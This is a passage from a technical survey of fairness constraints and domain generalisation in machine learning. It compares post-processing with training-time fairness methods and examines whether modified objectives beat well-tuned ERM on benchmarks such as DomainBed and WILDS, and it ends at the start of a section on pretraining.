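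Some later work supports this conclusion. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) splits training-time methods into two steps, ordinary training and then a learned correction of the predictions, and finds that the result matches joint training almost exactly. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) compares optimal decision rules with a training-time method on the Adult income data. The optimal rules had a better trade-off between fairness and performance, and the trained model had in effect learned group-specific cutoffs without access to the group label.

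Other results favour adding the fairness requirement during training. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), a penalty method reached 83.3% accuracy on Adult with an equalised-odds gap of 2.3 points, while threshold adjustment reached 80.3% with a gap of 2.1. The comparison doesn't show whether the two underlying scores were equally good, which is the problem that unprocessing addresses. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) finds that the training-time version of its approach often does better than the post-training version. The advantage was largest on COMPAS, a small criminal-justice dataset that Cruz and Hardt had excluded because of problems with its data. This fits the theory, because probabilities are harder to estimate from few examples.

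Threshold adjustment also had the better trade-offs in *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which used synthetic training data designed to protect privacy. Tuning the reductions method did not change the ranking. Combining the two approaches seems to add little. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), the combination usually performed between the two methods used alone. Even so, some papers still state that training-time methods typically have the best trade-off, for example *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

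Cutoffs can also fail in practice. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a standard threshold-adjustment tool to data from lending, health care, education and other fields, fitting the cutoffs on the training data. The tool reduced the demographic-parity gap in 9 of 14 cases where the gap had exceeded 20 points, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it had been below 5 points. All five failures on large gaps reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or fitted the cutoffs on held-out data, as Cruz and Hardt had done.

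*Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes a system that flags students at risk, in which two correction methods treated the smaller group as disadvantaged regardless of outcomes. For residency status, the smaller group was already better off, so both methods gave it a further advantage.

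## Do fairness constraints help when the distribution shifts?

A fairness constraint rules out some models, so it cannot lower the minimum risk when $P$ and $Q$ are the same. But when the training data misrepresent one group, the model with the lowest risk under $P$ may do badly under $Q$, and a constraint that excludes it can improve accuracy under $Q$.

### Recovering from biased data

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that equal opportunity can completely undo some kinds of bias. In their model, group B makes up a fraction $r$ of the population and group A makes up the rest. The best possible classifier, $f^*$, approves the same share of each group and is wrong about a random fraction $\eta$ of people in each. The test data follow this distribution, but the training data include each positive example from group B with probability $\beta_+$ and each negative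 one with probability $\beta_-$. Labellers then mislabel each remaining positive example from B as negative with probability $\nu$.

Suppose that $\eta = 0.3$ and that the data omit 90% of the B applicants who would repay a loan, with no other bias. Of every 100 B applicants whom $f^*$ approves, 70 would repay and 30 would default. The training data contain all 30 defaulters but only 7 of the repayers, so ERM rejects everyone in B.

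Equal opportunity prevents this if B is small enough. A model that rejects everyone in B has a true positive rate of zero there, so under the constraint it must also reject everyone in A who would repay. If $f^*$ approves 100 applicants, 25 of them from B, rejecting those 25 saves about 6 training errors, but rejecting the 75 from A adds 30, so the constrained learner keeps $f^*$.

In general, with unlimited data, ERM under equal opportunity recovers $f^*$ if

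$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\left[(1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_-\right] > 0,$$
$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\left[(1-\eta)\beta_- - \eta\beta_+(1-2\nu)\right] > 0.$$

The first inequality means that $f^*$ makes fewer training errors than a classifier that rejects everyone, and the second means that it makes fewer than one that approves everyone. If B is at most a quarter of the population and $\eta$ is below one third, both inequalities hold however severe the bias, as long as some correctly labelled examples of each kind remain.

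If the first inequality fails, the constraint does harm. Suppose B makes up 70% of the population in the same example. Rejecting the 70 applicants from B now avoids about 16 training errors, while rejecting the 30 from A adds only 12. The constrained learner therefore rejects everyone, whereas plain ERM would reject only B.

The choice of constraint also matters. The bias removes or relabels B's positive examples regardless of their features, so $f^*$ still has equal true positive rates on the biased data. Under label bias, however, a mislabelled repayer whom $f^*$ approves counts as a false positive, so equalised odds excludes $f^*$. When positive examples are missing instead, equalised odds works, but demographic parity fails because $f^*$ approves a smaller share of the remaining B applicants.

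Giving B's positive examples more weight, until they are as common as A's, corrects either bias alone but not both together. Suppose a quarter of each group is positive and $\eta = 0$. If the data omit two thirds of B's negatives and labellers mislabel half of its positives, a quarter of B's remaining examples have positive labels, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the people in B whom $f^*$ approves have negative labels, so $f^*$ has the same training error as a rule that differs only in rejecting all of B, and ERM may choose either.

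These results depend on the two groups having equal base rates and equal noise. If $f^*$ approved 50% of A and 25% of B, with $\eta = 0.3$ in both, its true positive rates would be 70% and 44%, so equal opportunity would exclude $f^*$ even on unbiased data.

### When parity raises the test error

In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) describe each model by its risk profile, the list of its risks on each group. Under subpopulation shift, this profile is the same for $P$ and $Q$, and only the weights used to average the group risks change.

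Suppose that ERM has an error of 10% on the majority and 30% on the minority, while the best model with equal errors has 18% on both. The majority makes up 90% of the training data. If it makes up 70% of the test data, ERM has an average error of 16%, so enforcing parity makes the result worse. At 50%, ERM's error is 20% and parity helps. In general, let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be ERM's risks on the majority and the minority, and $R'$ the risk of the parity model. Parity helps only if the majority's share of $Q$ is below

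$$\frac{R_2 - R'}{R_2 - R_1},$$

which is 60% here. If the constraint works by levelling down and does not reduce the minority's risk at all, the threshold is zero or negative, and no change in proportions makes parity worthwhile.

Maity and colleagues also ask when a constraint recovers the best model for $Q$ exactly, assuming that this model satisfies the constraint. Suppose the constraint requires all groups to have the same risk $u_y$ on examples with label $y$. For any model that meets it, the training risk is

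$$\sum_{g,y} P(g,y)\,u_y = \sum_y P(y)\,u_y.$$

Because the group proportions have dropped out, the learner can recover from a change in the mix of groups within each label, however large. The constraint gives no protection against a change in the label proportions, though the learner still finds the right model if that change is too small to alter which fair model has the lowest risk. In Blum and Stangl's setting, the missing positives change both proportions, so recovery depends on an inequality.

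The constraint may therefore not help even when the best model for $Q$ is fair, because a different fair model may fit the training proportions better.

An experiment on the COMPAS criminal-justice data agrees with this theory. Maity and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, with four groups defined by race and gender, and created a test set with equal numbers from each group and unchanged label proportions. Enforcing equalised odds raised accuracy on this set from 63.4% to 65.2%, but lowered it from 66.8% to 66.0% on data with the original proportions. Reweighting the groups could target the same balanced population but, unlike the constraint, it requires knowing the test proportions.

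### From one hospital to another

Real shifts often change the data within each group as well. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise skin conditions from 12,024 American cases. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other American cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common than among American patients of the same age and sex, and images of the same condition also differed between the two datasets.

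Enforcing fairness before deployment can make matters worse. In a second study, Schrouff and colleagues used records from general intensive-care units to predict which patients would stay longer than three days, and tested the model on cardiac units in the same medical centre. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the model served patients aged 45 to 64 relatively badly in the general units and relatively well in the cardiac ones. Adjusting the predictions to satisfy equalised odds in the general units had these effects:

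| | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest accuracy gap between age groups (points) | 7 | 0.8 | about 7 | 11.4 |

The equalised-odds gap in the cardiac units rose from 0.05 to 0.16. A correction that suits one pattern of errors can make the opposite pattern worse.

A model's fairness carries over to a new setting under certain conditions. Its equalised-odds gap stays the same if the distribution of inputs given group and label does not change. Its demographic-parity gap stays the same if the distribution of inputs given group alone does not change. Schrouff and colleagues test for such stability by comparing each variable between the two settings after reweighting the data to balance that variable's causes. The test requires data from the new setting and an assumed causal graph, and it can miss a shift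 when there are few examples.

One earlier method uses only input features that meet these conditions. It cannot handle a direct change in how the label depends on its causes. In the intensive-care data, no observed variable would have met the conditions. Other methods require unlabelled test data or assume a particular type of shift.

Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Dr. FERMI*, avoid these requirements by making the fairness penalty itself a worst-case objective:

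$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_P[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)] + \lambda \max_{P'\in\mathcal U} \rho(\theta; P').$$

Here $\rho$ measures how strongly predictions depend on group membership under $P'$, in effect using the chi-squared penalty of f-FERM. As with f-FERM, training converges with batches of any size. But the fairness guarantee holds in the new population only if the ambiguity set $\mathcal U$ and the penalty weight $\lambda$ are chosen suitably, and nobody can verify that without data from that population. The version shown here also evaluates the accuracy term only under $P$, so it protects fairness but not accuracy when the distribution shifts.

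### Removing information about the group

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2025) that fairness research mixes three aims: equalising a statistic such as the approval rate across groups, predicting as well as possible for every group when $P = Q$, and learning from biased data to predict well on unbiased data. Fair representation learning trains features that contain no information about a person's group. Researchers developed it to equalise approval rates, but have also applied it to the other two aims.

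Jones and colleagues divide an input into features $X_Z$ that the disease causes and features $X_A$ that the group causes, such as skin colour around a lesion. They call a dataset biased if $X_A$ helps to predict the label $Y$ when $X_Z$ is already known. This can happen in three ways:

- The disease looks different in different groups, for instance because doctors diagnose one group later (a presentation disparity).
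- The disease is more common in one group (a prevalence disparity).
- Doctors label the same condition differently in different groups (an annotation disparity).

Their main theorem concerns two properties that such a method should have. Removing group information is effective if ERM's features would have contained it. It is harmless if the remaining features are as informative about the test labels as the whole input. With $I$ for mutual information, the argument is short:

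$$\text{effective} \Rightarrow I_P(Y;X_A\mid X_Z) > 0, \qquad \text{harmless} \Rightarrow I_Q(Y;X_A\mid X_Z) = 0.$$

The first implication holds because a well-trained ERM model uses $X_A$ only if it helps to predict the training labels. The second holds because features without group information can depend only on $X_Z$, so $X_A$ must add nothing at test time. The two conclusions cannot both be true if $P = Q$.

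The weak point is the assumption that ERM will not make a model rely on a feature it does not need. Nagarajan and colleagues found that this can happen with finite data and ordinary training. Jones and colleagues accept that removing group information might therefore help even when $P = Q$, by acting as a regulariser, but they doubt that this matters for large models trained to convergence on large datasets.

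Their experiments used chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs from five datasets, with eleven combinations of dataset and group attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased and created three biased versions by altering half of one group's positive examples. One version reduced the images' sharpness, another dropped the examples, and the third relabelled them as negative. In 660 training runs, they compared ERM with two methods of removing group information, one of which works within each class.

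When both training and test data were unbiased, the main removal method lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all eleven combinations. With biased training data and unbiased test data, it helped the disadvantaged group only when the bias affected image sharpness and the group was easy to recognise from the image, and then by at most a few points. It helped little with the other two biases, and where groups were hard to recognise, it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups.

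Blum and Stangl's model suggests why. In it, losing half of a group's positives misleads ERM only if $\eta$ exceeds one third, so ERM may have needed little correction. When positives are mislabelled, the method that operates within each class enforces equalised odds, which rules out the right classifier.

Across the eleven combinations, the method tended to do better relative to ERM when the group was easier to recognise, with a rank correlation of 0.60 for the unaltered group and 0.56 for the disadvantaged one. But the six combinations with the most recognisable groups all used chest X-rays, so the type of image or the size of the dataset could explain the pattern.

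### Invariance and toxic comments

Group membership can also act as a spurious feature. In the CivilComments data, about 28% of comments mentioning black people are labelled toxic, compared with 11% overall. A classifier may therefore learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues tested whether IRM prevents this. They selected comments so that mention of an identity agreed with the toxic label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time at test, the same rates at which colour agrees with the label in Colored MNIST. They then trained logistic regression on sentence embeddings from a pretrained language model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

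| Identity mentioned | ERM, training distribution | IRM, training distribution | ERM, test | IRM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

IRM did better than ERM on the test data for three of the four identities and reduced unfairness between groups. But half the comments in each environment were toxic, so guessing would be 50% accurate, and Adragna and colleagues estimate that a fully invariant model could reach about 80%. The IRM model also relied on comment length, which had a stable relation to toxicity in these environments. Length does not make a comment toxic, though, and the relation could fail on another website.

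### Users who leave

ERM can itself cause a shift that harms a minority. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service, such as speech recognition, whose users leave when it works badly for them. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users and the current model has risk $R_k$ on that group, the expected number of users in the next round is

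$$\lambda_k' = \lambda_k\,s(R_k) + b_k,$$

where $s(R_k)$ is the fraction who stay and $b_k$ is the number of new users. The provider retrains on whoever is using the service, so a shrinking group has less and less influence on the model.

In one of their examples, the model is a single number with squared loss, and the right answer is $-1$ for one group and $1$ for the other. A group with risk $R$ keeps a fraction $s(R) = e^{-R}$ of its users each round. With equal numbers of new users, predicting 0 gives both groups a risk of 1 and keeps them the same size. But this balance is unstable, because each round of retraining multiplies a small imbalance by $3/e \approx 1.10$. Eventually the prediction approaches one group's answer, and the other group's risk is then close to 4, so only about 2% of its users stay each round.

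The remedy is DRO with a chi-squared ball large enough to contain every group's distribution. If each group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, a radius of $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ is enough. For $\alpha = 0.2$ this radius is 16, although $1/\alpha - 1 = 4$ would also be enough, because no group's distribution can give an example more than $1/\alpha$ times its original weight. The worst-case risk over the ball is then an upper bound on every group's risk, and the provider needs to know $\alpha$ but not who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if this worst-case risk stays low enough, no group's share falls below $\alpha$, although the condition is hard to check in practice.

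In a simulated classification task, the minority's accuracy under ERM fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs, while DRO kept it at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues also built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets with the autocomplete and say whether they would keep using it. They then used the answers to simulate how the user base would change. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, with only a slight decline for the majority. The departures were simulated, and the workers typed assigned tweets instead of their own.

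Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, apply the same idea to pretrained language models, replacing ERM with DRO when fine-tuning BERT models. Their method infers groups of sentences from the model's internal representations and concentrates on the highest losses. They report large reductions in stereotyped predictions, such as a preference for "his" in a sentence about a doctor, with little loss of performance. These results concern bias that fine-tuning amplifies, so they don't show whether the method reduces errors in a new population.

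Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the examples with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

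## Do the modified objectives outperform well-tuned empirical risk minimisation?

Modified objectives can beat ERM on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, but researchers built those benchmarks to expose a weakness of ERM. On benchmarks not designed for this purpose, most of the modified objectives do about as well as carefully tuned ERM. Either ERM is already close to the best possible method for these problems, or the benchmarks lack the shifts that the other objectives are designed to handle. There is evidence for both explanations.

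### DomainBed

Early papers on domain generalisation used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, so it was hard to tell whether a gain came from a new algorithm or a better training recipe. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with eight other algorithms under identical conditions. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, PACS and Terra Incognita (photographs of wild animals). They held out each domain in turn, trained on the others, and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

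The table gives the average percentage accuracy on held-out domains for three ways of choosing the settings. MMD, like CORAL, matches the distribution of features across domains.

| Method | All datasets, settings from training domains | All datasets, settings from cross-validation over domains | All datasets, settings from test domain | Colored MNIST, training domains | Colored MNIST, cross-validation | Colored MNIST, test domain |
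|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 32.2 | 61.2 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 | 51.9 | 31.2 | 58.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 29.9 | 57.6 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 42.6 | 63.4 |

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on the training domains, the best method, CORAL, scored only 0.2 points above ERM. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of their methods for choosing settings.

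Their version of ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made that comparison. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7%, while the best published result was 84.5%. They suspect the improvement came from a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and point out that other algorithms might gain from the same changes.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the penalties help so little because a penalty that narrows the gap between training error and error on a new domain can also raise the training error. It proposes minimising the penalty only among models that already have the lowest empirical risk, which can help only if several such models exist. With unlimited data from the two usual training environments of Colored MNIST, only the colour rule would qualify.

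### Choosing settings without test data

IRM clearly outperforms ERM on Colored MNIST, with 70.2% accuracy against 58.5%, only when researchers choose the settings using data from the test domain. In practice, nobody has such data before deployment.

The Colored MNIST figures are averages over the three possible test environments. In the usual split, the reversed environment is the test environment, and the best predictor under $P$ uses colour and scores 10% at test. When the reversed environment is one of the two training environments, colour predicts the label correctly on about half of the pooled images, so the best predictor uses shape and scores 75%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%, close to the 52.0% that ERM achieved.

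Researchers usually choose settings by holding out part of each training domain and picking the model that is most accurate on it. This is a form of ERM, because the held-out examples follow $P$. A strong IRM penalty lowers accuracy on the training domains, so it is not selected. IRM then does no better than ERM, although some of the rejected settings would have done better.

An alternative is to train on all but one of the training domains, test on the one left out, and repeat for each domain. On Colored MNIST this leaves only one domain to train on. Within any one domain, colour or its reverse predicts the label better than shape does, so the training data contain no evidence that colour is unreliable.

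This cross-validation also gave lower accuracy overall. For ERM the difference was 3.2 points, but most of it came from Colored MNIST, and on the other six datasets it was about 0.8 points. But Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue that cross-validation over domains is the better method, because accuracy on familiar domains overestimates accuracy on new ones. Their experiments used linear models on fixed features, which made it practical to tune regularisation strength precisely.

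Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings. When they used the test domain to choose settings, they allowed each algorithm only 20 evaluations on it, one for each combination of settings, and they do not regard the results as a valid benchmark. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that some earlier papers may have used test data this way without disclosing it, and recommends evaluating each trained model on several test domains.

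Even when test data is used for model selection, IRM's small lead in the overall average depends on one dataset, Colored MNIST. Without it, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM 69.0%.

### WILDS and ERM++

WILDS, a 2021 benchmark, collects datasets whose shifts arise in real use. In one, a model predicts the star ratings of Amazon reviews and is tested on reviewers who wrote none of the training reviews. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results for this dataset from the public WILDS leaderboard. ERM has an average accuracy of 72.0%, compared with 71.1% for CORAL, 70.3% for IRM and 70.0% for Group DRO.

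The leaderboard ranks methods by accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so a model cannot score well by predicting accurately only for the easy reviewers. ERM scores 54.2% on this measure and Group DRO 53.3%, even though Group DRO optimises for the worst case. The best method, LISA, scores 54.7%, but its lead over ERM is smaller than the uncertainty in ERM's score.

DomainBed tuned only a few settings of ERM, such as the learning rate and weight decay. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, kept the objective and improved the rest of the training procedure:

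- They trained until accuracy on validation data from the training domains stopped improving, then retrained on all the data, including the validation examples.
- They started from better pretrained weights, and trained the new final layer before adjusting the other layers.
- They averaged the network's parameters over the course of training, which keeps the result closer to the pretrained weights.

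On five DomainBed datasets, these changes raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 64.2% to 68.9%. CORAL without the changes reached 64.5%, and the best earlier combination of methods reached 68.1%. With a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, the average rose from 61.1% to 78.6%. Part of these gains comes from different pretrained weights rather than better use of the same resources.

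Other methods also add less to a stronger baseline. Teterwak and colleagues found that adding MIRO, which keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones, improved ordinary ERM by 1.7 points but ERM++ by only 0.5.

### New comparisons on video and sensor data

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar study of models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and chose all settings on the training domains. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ERM, the best of eight specialised methods, and a model trained on the test domain. Optical flow is the estimated motion between video frames.

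| Task | Inputs | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | Video, audio, optical flow | 63.0 | 68.1 | 74.5 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | Video, audio, optical flow | 67.9 | 71.4 | 91.7 |
| Motor faults | Vibration, sound | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment | Video, audio, text | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the improvements over ERM marginal. That is fair for sentiment, where the gain was 1.0 point, but not for motor faults, where it was 8.3 points. Choosing the best of eight methods after seeing the test results exaggerates the gains. The best method also differed between tasks. MBCD led on the kitchen data with video and audio but did worse than ERM on motor faults.

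Still, three of the methods had a higher average than ERM in all ten combinations of dataset and inputs that Dong and colleagues tested with several training domains. MOOSA, which adds tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another, was ahead by 3.5 points on average, and JAT, a form of domain-adversarial training, by 1.9. This is better evidence for modified training than DomainBed provided, but the comparison lacks a baseline as strong as ERM++.

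A larger study found almost no benefit from changing the objective alone. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) trained models to recognise activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. They ran more than 410,000 experiments with 13 objectives and tested the models either on a new dataset or with the phone in a new position on the body. None of the alternatives was significantly better than ERM on average, and several were significantly worse on new datasets.

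Across all the settings they tried, ERM++ beat plain ERM in 52.9% of runs, CORAL in 40.6%, Group DRO in 39.9% and V-REx in 33.6%. A practitioner who picked settings at random would usually do better with plain ERM than with CORAL, Group DRO or V-REx.

Combining changes worked better than making them singly. On new datasets, the best combination used ERM++ and a network layer that adapts its filters to each input, and reached 70.5%, 2.9 points above plain ERM. On new positions, the best combination also included self-supervised pretraining and reached 52.5%, a gain of 4.9 points. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Napoli and Borin chose the two combinations from hundreds by test accuracy. The adaptive layer alone gave a significant gain of 1.4 points on new datasets without changing the objective.

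Model selection was again a large part of the problem. When Napoli and Borin combined all three kinds of change, selecting checkpoints on the training domains gave only 53% of the gain on new datasets that selecting them on test data would have given, and 26% on new positions.

### How close ERM is to the best possible

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, offer a theoretical explanation for results like these. They assume that training and test domains are independent draws from one distribution over domains, that $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in every domain, and that the goal is a low average error on new domains. With $n$ training domains and $m$ examples from each, the expected excess risk of ERM for typical model classes is at most of order

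$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first term is the ordinary sampling error for $mn$ examples. The second is the error from having seen only $n$ domains. With 10 domains and 1,000 examples from each, the terms are 0.01 and 0.32, ignoring constant factors. Collecting ten times as many examples from the same domains reduces the first term to 0.003 and leaves the second unchanged.

Gouk and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate for every problem that meets the assumptions. They consider two extreme cases. If all domains are identical, the task is ordinary learning from $mn$ examples, where the best possible rate is $1/\sqrt{mn}$. If each domain consists of a single example, the $m$ samples from each training domain are all copies of it, so the learner has only $n$ distinct examples and the best possible rate is $1/\sqrt n$. An algorithm that must handle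 both cases cannot beat the sum of the two rates by more than a constant factor.

One might hope to do better when the domains resemble each other. Gouk and colleagues examine two such cases and again find little room for improvement over ERM. In one of them, every input that occurs in one domain also occurs in all the others, and its probability differs between domains by at most a factor $\rho$. The excess risk of ERM is then at most

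$$2\rho\,C_{mn} + (\rho - 1)\,\mathbb E[\hat R(\hat f)],$$

where $C_{mn}$ measures the complexity of the model class and shrinks like $1/\sqrt{mn}$, and $\hat R(\hat f)$ is the training error. If the model fits the training data perfectly, the second term vanishes, so a large enough sample from a single domain is sufficient.

Rosenfeld and colleagues cite a related 2021 proof that ERM is optimal in a linear setting even when the new domains lie outside the range of the training domains.

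An algorithm can still beat ERM on problems with additional structure that it can exploit. The assumption about $P(y \mid x)$ also excludes Colored MNIST, where the same coloured digit has different label probabilities in different environments. The result concerns average error. To achieve low error on nearly every new domain, Dwork and colleagues' near-optimal method minimises the highest training error instead.

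The theory does suggest a way to improve ERM itself. A complex model can overfit to the training domains as well as to the examples in them, and there are far fewer domains than examples. Gouk and colleagues therefore recommend stronger regularisation than would be best for new examples from those domains.

### Accuracy on the line

On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy under $P$ also have higher accuracy under $Q$. Miller and colleagues called this pattern "accuracy on the line" in 2021. It suggests that we can do better on new domains by training a more accurate model, as Teterwak and colleagues did. But the pattern seems to conflict with the evidence on spurious features, since relying on such a feature raises accuracy under $P$ and should lower it under $Q$.

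Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern comes from the choice of benchmarks. They find that most popular datasets contain no shift that makes reliance on spurious features harmful, so these datasets cannot test whether a method prevents that reliance.

The colour and shape rules show how this can happen. Suppose that shape is right on 75% of images everywhere, while colour is right on 85% in training and $b$% at test. A model that follows colour on a random fraction $t$ of images and shape on the rest has these accuracies, in per cent:

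$$\text{training: } 75 + 10t, \qquad \text{test: } 75 + (b - 75)\,t.$$

If $b = 80$, colour is less reliable at test than in training, but models that use it more are still more accurate in both. Test accuracy rises linearly with training accuracy, and the colour rule that ERM selects is the most accurate. If $b = 10$, each percentage point of training accuracy gained by following colour lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points. Reliance on colour lowers test accuracy, and so can be detected by the benchmark, only when $b$ is below 75.

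*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states a similar condition for real datasets. The spurious correlation must either reverse at test time or become weak enough relative to the noise. Benchmarks that meet the condition through a reversal do not show a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies, so researchers can use this correlation to screen existing datasets.

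Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues audited still showed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that these included many of the image datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS. Only a few datasets met their conditions. The text dataset CivilComments contains the kind of spurious correlation that concerns them. To find more such datasets, they suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that change how the data arise without the researchers intervening.

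Stanford HAI gives a medical example of a flaw that a poor benchmark can miss. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube to detect a collapsed lung would fail on untreated patients, but it could still score well on test images from another hospital if those also showed mostly treated patients.

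Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also questioned whether the DomainBed datasets are realistic. They noted that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect labelled cartoons, and suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

Benchmarks with accuracy on the line still measure how well a model performs on images from new cameras or in new styles. ERM's results on them are good evidence about shifts of that kind but poor evidence about cases like the chest tube. How much the DomainBed result matters for an application therefore depends on which kind of shift is likely there.

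A benchmark can also contain both kinds of shift. Suppose we replace a model with one that has higher accuracy under $P$, and test accuracy rises from 70% to 90% on half of the images but falls from 60% to 50% on the rest. The average rises from 65% to 70%, which hides the decline. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, a method that searches for such subsets. On widely used benchmarks, it found coherent groups of test examples on which models with higher accuracy under $P$ had lower accuracy. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set.

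A search for reversed correlations will tend to find some by chance. Mislabelled examples can also produce them, because a better model disagrees with more of the wrong labels. But the examples within each subset had something in common, which is less likely if the cause was chance or mislabelling, and mislabelling could hardly account for more than half of a test set.

### Where modified objectives do better

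The modified objectives most clearly outperform ERM when the shift matches the objective's assumption and the learner has the information the objective needs. For instance, Idrissi and colleagues found that reweighting known groups raised average worst-group accuracy, even though they tuned ERM just as carefully. Adversarial training has a much larger advantage over ERM against small, deliberate changes to an input.

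*OoD Bench* (2022) also found that performance depends on the type of shift. It separates benchmarks where the main change is new kinds of input from those where the main change is in how features correlate with labels. Algorithms that did well on one group had limitations on the other, so averaging over both can make a useful algorithm look no better than ERM.

Sometimes it is better to keep the ERM objective and give the model more information. Suppose two equally common groups of people prefer opposite labels on 40% of sentences, and members of each group follow their group's preference 80% of the time. A model that sees only the sentence can predict half of these labels correctly, while one that also knows the group can predict 80%. Knowing the group therefore lowers the overall error by 12 percentage points, which no change to the objective could achieve for a model that sees only the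 sentence.

Zhu and colleagues call this situation posterior drift and prove a lower bound on the gain from extra information about the domain. The bound is larger when the best label differs more often between domains and when the better-informed model can be more confident. They tested the idea on sentences where annotators often disagreed about the sentiment. ERM and Group DRO both reached 49.1%, and IRM reached 48.1%. Giving ERM the annotator's demographic profile, with information such as age and the region where they grew up, raised its result to 90.5%, a surprisingly large gain for such information.

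The gain was much smaller for Amazon reviews, where the additional input was 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile from 55.1% to 56.4%. On PACS, where the right label does not depend on the style of the picture, the largest CLIP model that Zhu and colleagues tested scored 98.6% with or without a description of the style.

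## Does large-scale pretraining remove the problem?

CLIP models learn to match images with their captions, usually from at least 400 million pairs collected from the web. Their training minimises an average loss and has no term for robustness. On PACS, a dataset of pictures in four styles, the largest CLIP model that Zhu and colleagues tested scored about 13 points higher than the well-tuned ERM of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

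Such results have two possible explanations. Varied data may teach a model features that still work when the style changes, such as the outline of a dog, which would be learned robustness. Or the web may already contain so many cartoons and sketches that the supposed test domain is part of $P$, so the model has good coverage and there is no shift. Either would produce a high score on PACS, and someone who only wants to classify cartoons need not care which is right. The difference matters for data that the web lacks, such as images from a new medical scanner, where coverage can't help.

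Training two models on the same number of images, with the test style removed from one training set, can distinguish between the explanations. The two models should score about the same on that style if pretraining teaches robustness, but the model that never saw the style should do much worse if the gains come from coverage.

### Early evidence of leakage

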